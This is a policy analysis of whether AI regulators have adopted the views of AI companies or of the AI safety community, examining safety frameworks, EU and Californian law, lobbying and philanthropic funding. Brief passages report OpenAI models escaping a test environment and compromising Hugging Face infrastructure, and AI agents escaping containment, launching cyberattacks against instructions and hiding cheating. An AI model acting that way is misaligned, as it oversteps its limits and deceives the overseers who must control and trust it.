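In 1983 NIH approved a test by Californian scientists who wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria modified to reduce frost damage. Activists sued, and in 1985 a federal appeals court blocked the test because NIH had not adequately considered what might happen if the bacteria spread. Of the cases in this history, this one comes closest to passing all four parts of the test for cognitive capture. A committee that had grown out of Asilomar approved an outdoor release without the review that the law required.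 The evidence is weakest on the cause, since NIH may have neglected the review through inexperience and not because its officials thought in terms of laboratories. Field tests went ahead in 1987 without apparent harm, so the biologists were probably right about the bacteria, but NIH had not done the work needed to find out before it approved the release.

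## Whether AI regulators have adopted the companies' view

The biologists at Asilomar sorted experiments by estimated danger and matched each grade to a level of containment. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a similar policy for its own models. It described "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, and promised stricter safeguards for models that reached a higher level. Within about two years, policies like it had become the basis of an international agreement, a European code and a Californian law. Some critics take this as a sign that officials have come to think about AI as the companies do.

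The charge has four premises:

1. Governments depend on frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, for knowledge and for access to the models.
2. The companies supply the categories that people use to discuss the risks.
3. Officials adopt those categories.
4. Other harms and other remedies then drop out of consideration.

Each premise could be true without the next. The evidence for the first two is fairly good, but it cannot establish the charge alone.

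Critics also disagree about whether companies push for stricter or weaker rules. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), according to the abstract reproduced on Longterm Wiki, Thomas Metcalf warns that powerful organisations could use AI safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Stigler would have expected this, since large companies can afford costly tests more easily than start-ups can. But most of the policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) feared the opposite, weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using policy against competitors, and one economist thought that barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Both dangers may be real, but critics need to specify which one a particular rule illustrates.

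### Dependence on the companies

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies, which have the expertise but also their own interests. Officials have few other sources of expertise, since companies build nearly all notable models, according to Stanford HAI.

Government testers may also depend on companies for access to their models. When the US AI Safety Institute agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to test their models, it had no legal power to make them cooperate. Yew and Judge note in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that Britain's equivalent often withholds its test results and does not reveal whether companies acted on them. The British institute cites security and intellectual property, which are reasonable grounds, but outsiders cannot tell how independent its judgments are without this information.

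Dependence on industry is normal, and an official can use a company's facts without adopting its opinions. Some regulatory approaches rely on it deliberately. In a safety case, the developer presents a structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough, and the regulator reviews it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists as an advantage that the developer, who usually knows most, has to work out which safety practices are adequate. It also lists the drawback that regulators who no longer have to specify those practices may rely more on industry for information and develop less expertise of their own.

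### What policy experts reported

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews with current and former congressional staff, academics, a foundation's grantmakers, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They interviewed nobody from a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture (influence over research, for instance through funding and computing power) in 10, the selective release of information in 9, and cultural capture through status in 7.

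Agenda-setting is closest of these to the second premise. A think-tank executive said company policies such as Anthropic's had in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An expert in Britain complained that this turns a political question, in which many groups have a stake, into a technocratic one. On status, interviewees described executives who dismiss outside experts as out of date and say only "builders" understand AI. One interviewee said elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

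The counts show what these experts considered important, and the table may have prompted some of their answers. The sample was small and not random. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, and none suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as Kwak says bank supervisors identified with finance. But there were hardly any AI rules in early 2024, so there was little to capture. The study is good evidence that companies were trying to set the agenda, but much weaker evidence about whether they succeeded.

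### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in news reports. They listed 27 mechanisms in five groups, from lobbying to "ethics washing". Two researchers then read each of 100 articles and recorded every mechanism they saw, finding 249 instances. Seventy-five of the articles came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the other 25 came from a collection the researchers had shared among themselves.

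That number depends heavily on judgment. The two readers at first marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles, some of the same ones in another 44, and none of the same ones in 35. They then settled their differences by discussion. The choice of articles also mattered. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but in 3% of those from Reuters. One of the most common groups covers companies that break or stretch copyright, privacy and competition law. This may be serious misconduct, but it isn't capture, because a company that had captured its regulator would have less need to break the rules.

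One mechanism on the list, "Government adopting industry framing", concerns cognitive capture. Birhane and colleagues record it when officials adopt, repeat or only consider positions that industry favours while ignoring or diminishing others. It appeared most often alongside arguments about economic competitiveness, in eight articles. But a news report can usually show only that a minister and a company said similar things, not where the minister got the idea. Birhane and colleagues accept that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency.

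### What companies tell agencies in writing

Public comments are a more direct record of what reaches officials. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information from ten US federal agencies. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the method against comments they had marked by hand.

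In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as companies did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, so companies may leave legal citations to their associations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

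This is a useful correction to the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with research papers. But the study compares comments of equal length, so it leaves out volume, which is how information capture works in Wagner's account. Businesses were also the largest group of commenters. The study covers the evidence that people sent to agencies, not what officials did with it. Companies can reach officials in other ways, and one that has met an official regularly for two years has less need to cite research.

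The main objection to the third premise is that much of the influence in these studies is ordinary lobbying. Google, for example, asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and Yew and Judge note that the final law does so, with some exceptions. Cédric O, a former minister who became a co-founder of the French company Mistral, lobbied for looser rules on its behalf. Legislators can grant such requests without having lost their independent judgment. They may know exactly whose interests they are serving, and they may be trading a concession for jobs or votes or find the argument convincing.

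### Safety frameworks from company policy to law

Companies' categories have entered AI law before. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* describes the US state of Washington's rules on facial recognition as a suspected case of regulatory capture. In December 2018 Microsoft published a list of what such a law should require, including documentation, independent testing and human review of important decisions. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted the technology halted until strict conditions were met, while Microsoft wanted to keep a ban out of consideration. The state's 2020 law required testing and human review but included no general ban. Its sponsor in the state senate worked for Microsoft, so the dispute involved a financial tie as well as competing ideas.

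Frontier safety frameworks are a larger case, and most of the steps are public. A framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Its core is an if-then commitment. If tests show that a model could, for example, substantially help someone build a biological weapon, the company must apply certain safeguards before going further.

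Anthropic published the first such safety policy in 2023, drawing on ideas from the non-profit testing group now called METR. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Two stronger remedies were already under discussion. An open letter in March 2023 had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told US senators that a government agency should license such models. If officials had simply taken their remedies from the companies, they might have adopted licensing then.

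*The Seoul commitments, May 2024.* At a summit organised by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. The governments adopted the if-then structure, including a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They extended it to companies that had no such policy and made the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the deadline. But the companies still set the thresholds, and nobody could penalise them for breaking the promise. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed in Seoul to work together on thresholds for severe risks. The Paris summit produced none, and by then the host government was focused largely on investment and economic opportunity.

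The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way for companies to comply with the AI Act, which requires them to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most powerful models. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting about a thousand participants, and they held separate workshops with the companies. They kept each company's own safety framework as the main instrument but made the company accountable for it to a regulator, the European AI Office, which receives the framework and a report on each model. The code always treats four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

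The experts' first draft had also listed large-scale discrimination as a main risk. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights were optional. Companies must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they have much more freedom to decide whether to include them. The use of AI to automate AI research, which some companies' own frameworks cover, was in the first draft too and also lost its separate place. The drafters' cuts were therefore not limited to risks that the companies had left out of their own frameworks.

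California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. A year earlier, the state legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors every year. Much of the industry opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their report favoured transparency. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. An earlier version would also have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

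| | Anthropic's policy (2023) | Seoul (2024) | EU code (2025) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the dangers | The company | The companies | The code names four, and companies look for others | The law defines catastrophic risk |
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The companies, with outside input | The companies, under the AI Office's supervision | The companies |
| Testing by outsiders | Left to the company | Where appropriate | Required, with exceptions | Companies disclose how far they use it |
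| Penalty | None | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

Governments therefore added a good deal to what the companies had offered. The duty to report incidents has already had some effect. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the European AI Office and the public. LawAI contrasts this with assessments that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

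But the companies kept control of the thresholds at every step. The Basel Committee gave banks similar control when it accepted their own risk models, and AI companies face a similar temptation. A company can avoid expensive safeguards by setting a threshold high or choosing a test on which its model is unlikely to reach it. The companies may not be doing this, but a regulator who considers it natural for them to set the thresholds is less likely to check.

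### Whether codifying company practice is capture

Lawmakers in most fields start from what the better firms already do, because somebody has tried the practice and knows roughly what it costs. Making a voluntary promise enforceable also makes it harder for a company to drop the promise when it becomes expensive. A government that had ignored the frameworks and invented its own tests in 2024 might well have done worse.

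A company can still gain from having its existing practices written into law. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want this because they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Existing practice also reveals little about what companies have chosen not to do. It is therefore a sensible starting point for lawmakers only if they compare it with something else.

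Yew and Judge argue that companies have used the frameworks to resist such comparisons. They say companies present the tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, which makes a voluntary framework look sufficient. Companies also describe the science of testing as "nascent", which makes binding rules look premature. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the tests look more rigorous, and companies can repeat the argument. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless, but they say that judging a safety measure only by its stated purpose can hide its effect on policy.

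The two claims are compatible, however, because a test can be good enough to prompt a company to take precautions and still be too crude for a legal standard that may stay in force for ten years. Amodei was also commenting on SB 1047, and in August 2024 he told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The argument becomes suspicious only if a company never says how good the tests would have to be before it accepted a binding rule. Officials could ask companies to specify this in advance.

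The charge is also hard to support because the companies disagree with each other. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* says that the US government had been persuaded to regulate in line with industry's expertise, but also that large parts of the industry fought hard against SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 53, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU's code as complying with California's rules. Meta refused to sign the code. Some companies had earlier wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI and leave general-purpose models alone, which is almost the opposite of a law built around frontier models. "The companies' view" is therefore too vague to trace. Critics can reply that rivals often share assumptions, such as that each company should measure its own risks, and this narrower claim is more plausible and easier to test.

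### Harms outside the frameworks

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched technical documents on seven leading families of AI models from 2022 to 2025 for words associated with various risks. Weapons and cyberattacks received growing attention, while addiction to AI and loss of skills from relying on it hardly appeared. Research showed a similar imbalance, with about 10 of 18,000 papers at the main AI conferences in 2025 concerning threats to mental health or thinking.

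A keyword search can miss relevant work, but a gap this large is probably real. It shows what companies and researchers focus on, though, and officials have focused on other subjects. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly to take a break. The EU's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act mostly concerned uses such as hiring, credit and policing.

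The fourth premise is therefore false of government as a whole, but it may still be true of particular offices. An agency that receives only frontier safety frameworks will hire people who understand weapons and cyberattacks and collect data on those subjects, as Haas's account of early regulation would predict. If its staff later have to judge a risk of mass discrimination, they may lack the data and expert colleagues they need.

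### The race with China

The companies' other main argument is that the United States is in an AI race with China and would lose its lead if it regulated AI. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said corporate representatives regularly made this argument to policymakers. Birhane and colleagues found that appeals to the national interest, including the "AI race", were the third most common justification in the articles they studied, after claims that regulation stifles innovation or creates red tape. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and describes it as a dominant policy paradigm that companies and governments use to justify dismantling oversight.

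The US government adopted this language. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, arguing that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. Birhane and colleagues describe it as a ban on state regulation, but a president cannot repeal state laws.

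It is harder to show that officials got the idea of an AI race with China from the companies. China's government announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American defence officials did not need lobbyists to tell them about it. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which cost the American chipmaker Nvidia sales. Officials who saw AI only as the industry did would have been unlikely to start with that restriction. The idea of a race can justify strict rules as well as lax ones, depending on which companies' sales the rules would affect.

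Whether safety rules would end the American lead is a separate question that depends largely on the kind of rule. If, to take invented numbers, American companies were eight months ahead and a new rule made them test each finished model for an extra month before release, their lead in released models would fall to seven months. It would stay there, because they could train the next model while testing the last one. If a rule instead slowed their development by 10% while Chinese companies continued at their old pace, the eight-month lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year and disappear in less than seven years. A duty to publish a safety framework is much more like the first rule, and may not delay releases at all.

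Officials who wanted to test the claim could also have looked at China, which has required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023. If rules were decisive, those assessments should have slowed Chinese companies too. Trump's order gave no estimate of how much state laws slowed companies down. It also argued that companies would struggle to follow fifty different sets of rules. That argument deserves consideration, but it supports a single national standard, which could be strict.

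Other American officials did not accept the frame. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, and California passed SB 53 two months later. In Europe, the usual argument is about competitiveness rather than victory. Birhane and colleagues cite a report that the European Commission uncritically took up the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act. But the economist Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had also urged simpler rules in a 2024 report for the Commission, so it did not get the idea only from technology companies.

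### Applying the four-part test

The frameworks partly meet the first requirement, a *traceable frame*. Dated documents show that the if-then structure appeared in company policies before any law. But METR, which helped devise it, belongs to the AI safety community, whose members also advised governments. The same documents could therefore support the charge that officials think as that community does. The *route* is well documented, from the summits to the drafting workshops in Brussels.

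The evidence on *untested alternatives* mostly favours the officials. California's legislature debated and passed a stricter bill before settling for a weaker one, and the EU's drafters considered a longer list of risks. The clearest gap is in government-set thresholds, which ministers agreed in Seoul to work on and then largely neglected. They may have had a good reason, since nobody knew how to set such thresholds well, but there is little public record of officials weighing the options.

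The last part of the test, whether decisions were *tilted against the mandate*, is the hardest to apply, because a legislature writes mandates and can choose a narrow law, while an agency works under a mandate that someone else wrote. The European AI Office is the regulator that this part fits best, since the AI Act is supposed to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The case for cognitive capture would be strong if the office accepted frameworks that ignored serious risks to those rights because its staff no longer thought of them as risks from AI models, but nobody has shown this so far.

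The origins of the race frame are weaker evidence of capture, because companies promoted it but governments had their own version first. There is stronger evidence in how the White House seems to have accepted, without much examination, the claim that safety rules would lose the country its lead. A captured agency would be expected to do this, but so would a president who already disliked regulation. Money may also have played a part, since Birhane and colleagues list large political donations from technology companies and from Elon Musk, who owns one. Separating these explanations would require the kind of evidence that Li obtained from the trade office, showing what particular officials believed about AI rules before the companies came to see them.

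## Whether AI regulators have adopted the safety community's view

Some critics think officials took their view of AI from the AI safety community rather than from AI companies. This community consists of researchers, funders and advocates, including METR, whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The critics describe it as small, close-knit and united by a belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. They say its donors pay to place people and ideas in government, and that policy then favours its concerns over other people's.

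### Critics who want opposite things

Some of these critics study the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and poor working conditions. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a 2023 Politico investigation, the AI researcher Deborah Raji worried that a focus on threats to humanity's survival would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the fear of an AI cataclysm "speculative science fiction". These critics generally want stricter rules for systems already in use.

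Opponents of regulation also make the charge. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By September 2026 officials were attacking effective altruism, a movement that seeks to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The movement is an important source of the safety community's money and staff. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

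Raji and Sacks both think the safety community has too much influence, but they disagree about what officials have neglected. Raji wants rules on bias and privacy, while Sacks wants the government to leave companies alone. Evidence that an agency ignored one of these options would not show that it ignored the other, so criticism from both sides does not strengthen the case that regulators have been captured.

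### How close-knit the community is

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) wrote the main study of the community's culture, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They looked at four activities through which the community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into a single epistemic community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads its books, takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends her evenings on the community's forums. The same group has influenced her reading, career and friendships without anyone bribing or pressuring her.

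In an interview for Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed described people who wore effective altruist merchandise and told her they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. This fits Kwak's account of how identity and relationships influence people. She also said that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. If the practice is common, officials may not realise that several of their advisers come from one network.

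Ahmed and colleagues describe how the AI safety community maintains its beliefs. They note that policymakers have turned to the community for solutions, but evidence from forums and prize competitions cannot show what officials did with its advice. Other critics have treated the study as if it showed this. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites it for the much stronger claim that the community's culture "drives much of today's research" and policymaking.

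Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the safety community is from researchers in AI ethics, who study fairness, accountability and present harms. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and recorded who co-authored with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If the specialists on each side had chosen their co-authors at random, the figure would have been about 51%.

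Safety and ethics researchers both collaborate mostly within their own fields. About 74% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists, and 68% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with others in ethics. But half of the researchers with at least two papers had published work that used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers partly by keyword, so the people they counted as safety researchers probably include many engineers with no connection to effective altruism.

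### Grants, fellowships and think tanks

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the community's largest funder. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, puts Open Philanthropy's grants in this field at $330 million by 2023.

In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the people who became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology specialists in government. Politico found that by October 2023 current and former fellows were working in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and on two important congressional committees. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given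 $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and $15.5 million in two months to the think tank RAND for work on AI and biosecurity.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Both accounts could be true if the early programme attracted people with these interests but did not require applicants to have them. The funder has been open about its broader aim, and one of its staff writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*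 that her team exists to increase the number of talented people working to prevent global catastrophes.

Critics sometimes give larger figures. One of the editors who spoke to Hendrix said that effective altruist and related non-profits spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. Politico did not confirm a figure that high, though Open Philanthropy refused to say how much it had spent after the first $3 million.

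A group that helps choose officials has influence before they start work, as with the ideological appointments that Kwak describes in finance. A fellowship gives the group less influence, because the senator or agency still decides whether to take the fellow and supervises her work. Other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. Supporters and critics of Horizon agree that offices accept such fellows because they have few technical staff of their own.

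In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the proposal off the public internet, which RAND said was because it was not final. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in their plan for AI law. They could have got the idea from Alstott, through congressional staff, or from Sam Altman of OpenAI, whom they had heard recommend licensing in public in May. Congress did not enact licensing.

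Researchers could test whether the fellowships have influence by comparing an office's bills and hearing questions before and after a fellow arrived with those from similar offices that had no fellow. A change only in the offices with fellows would be good evidence of influence, unless those offices had asked for a fellow because they were already growing more interested in AI.

### Checking the political attacks

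In September 2026 a memo against effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House wrote it. The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the people who built the movement's network.

The family ties described in the memo are real and were publicly disclosed. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its grant page disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario, who was then at OpenAI. The memo exaggerates Amodei's role in founding effective altruism, which Forlini traces to two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill,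 in 2009. Anthropic's leaders now play down their connection to the movement. Daniela Amodei has said of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology."

The Washington Examiner headline *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier 2026) also has some basis. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and his foundation supports many groups that warn about AI. But Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed, so the funding cannot have started as a way to help the company. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from the investment would go to his philanthropic work. Still, someone who invests in a company and funds its critics has a conflict of interest, wherever the profits go.

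The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) is less reliable. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who advised an OpenAI programme on public participation and, according to the foundation, once "lobbied for censorship of Donald Trump on Facebook". By the foundation's own description, Ovadya suggested alternatives to simply banning Trump or restoring his account, such as delaying his posts. These would still have restricted Trump, but less than a ban. The foundation also treats it as suspicious that RAND gets more than half of its money from the federal government, but this, if true, reduces private donors' control over RAND. It also groups disinformation experts with the safety community, though those experts mostly study present harms.

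### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other concerns

Critics of the safety community often assume that attention to one danger reduces attention to others. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* counters that a disaster on this scale deserves serious study even if it is unlikely.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested the assumption that reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about immediate harms. The first and third experiments had 3,000 and 4,800 participants, all in the United States. The second had 3,000, split equally between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat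 to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated various AI risks.

Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. The larger third experiment found no such drop (+0.11, not significant).

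This is good evidence that a few headlines do not distract the public, but the participants were not officials. They could also give every risk a high rating, whereas a legislature has limited time. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that people in Washington feel they will "get one shot" at AI before Congress loses interest. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI. If it devotes four of them to catastrophic risks, other harms lose four hearings, but if alarm about catastrophe leads it to add four hearings, they lose none. The experiments cannot show which happens.

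The wider record also does not suggest that the safety community displaced its rivals. Campos and Schiff write that AI ethics has been unusually successful at getting governments' attention, and that policy documents on AI commonly include large sections on it. In Europe, ethical concerns had shaped the AI Act before most politicians had heard of catastrophic AI risk. Some advocates even think that warning about extinction is a poor way to win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for campaign groups, find that public concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

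### Other reasons for officials to believe in severe risk

Officials could have learned to worry about catastrophic AI from people outside the community. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. Nichols (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator, a much broader call than a small movement could make alone. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans thought that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, so an elected official who shares this fear may have got it from voters.

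Some of this wider support is not independent of the community. The Center for AI Safety, a grantee of Open Philanthropy, published the 2023 statement on extinction risk that leading scientists and the heads of the main AI companies signed. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have long had ties to the community, so their signatures are weaker evidence of outside support than their prominence suggests.

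The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio is a better example. He was not an early member of the safety community, and in Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he admits that for years he minimised colleagues' warnings because he wanted to continue his research. He changed his mind after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Fortune (2025) reports that his non-profit, LawZero, later received money from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which also funds AI safety. This funding cannot explain his change of mind because it came afterwards.

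Members of the community also disagree about policy. Campos and Schiff describe one camp that wants to stop developing advanced AI until someone knows how to make it safe, and another that wants to use better AI models to do the safety research. Some members think OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the danger because they take it seriously, while others call them the main culprits. Experts at RAND recommended licensing, but in 2023 the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it looked "like picking winners". An official who consulted all of these people would hear that catastrophe was possible, but would still have to decide how to respond.

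Members of the safety community may agree about the danger because they have seen the same evidence. Volcanologists also know one another, train together and mostly agree that a rumbling volcano is dangerous. In a speech to the UN Security Council in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio cited recent incidents rather than thought experiments. He described AI agents that had escaped containment, launched cyberattacks contrary to their instructions and altered their answers to hide cheating. An official who became worried after those incidents was responding to events.

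That defence works less well for policies from 2023, when much of the case rested on forecasts and arguments. The field also may not check its own results thoroughly. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and found that none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining uncertainty. The sample is very small and only one person assessed it, but Navaie calculates that probably no more than about 28% of such papers cite a replication or audit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests one cause is that the field built institutions outside universities, escaping some of academia's faults but perhaps losing some of its strengths.

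People who already fear AI are also more likely to join the safety community, just as company boards may invite economists who already think well of chief executives. The members' agreement is therefore weaker evidence both that the danger is real and that the community changed their minds.

### The companies' hold on the safety community

The companies' influence and the safety community's influence, which critics usually present as rival explanations, may be partly the same, since many of the people who worry most about AI work for companies that build it. Campos and Schiff describe how, from about 2015, the field's leading figures moved toward industry, which had the best models, the most computing power and very high wages. In 2023 a senior Open Philanthropy official, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. The influences Kwak describes could pass from a company to the safety community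 through such jobs and friendships, and then to government. Researchers who need access to a company's models also have the same reason for caution that Zingales found among economists who need companies' data.

On 8 October 2026 Bengio called on employees who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. He argued that safety work there was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal. Drawing on his own experience, he warned these employees about motivated reasoning, in which people believe what they need to believe to keep doing work they love. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic and described colleagues as almost resigned to the race and focused on making their own work as safe as they could.

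There is a good case for staying, and Bengio concedes part of it. Employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. Someone less worried about safety might replace anyone who leaves. Staff can also still speak out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that important employees who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe. Their jobs evidently did not stop them from criticising the industry, though employees may find it easier to criticise a race that every company has joined than a particular decision by their own company.

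Bengio has a stake in the advice he gives, because he wants people to work for LawZero. He wrote that the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work that month. Researchers who joined him would depend less on companies and more on governments, which might one day ask them for advice about regulation. Others move to organisations that evaluate the companies. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he decided to join METR because competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He will bring useful inside knowledge, and perhaps some attachment to his former colleagues, as the Dutch supervisors did.

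The companies do not fully control the safety community. Some of its members have campaigned for a pause in AI development, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a strict Californian bill that much of the industry opposed. Any influence the companies have is probably subtler. For example, they might encourage researchers to study how to test and release powerful models safely, but not whether to build them. One could look for this influence by comparing safety researchers inside and outside the companies who held similar views when they started work, and checking whether their opinions on stricter remedies later diverged.

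### The four-part test, government by government

| Government | Traceable frame | Route into the agency | Untested alternatives | Decisions tilted against the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Met | Met | Not met | Not shown |
| United States under Biden | Partly met | Met | Mostly not met | Not shown |
| United States under Trump | Not shown | Weak | Not shown | Not shown |
| Britain | Mostly met | Met | Unclear | Not shown |
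| European Union | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Not shown |

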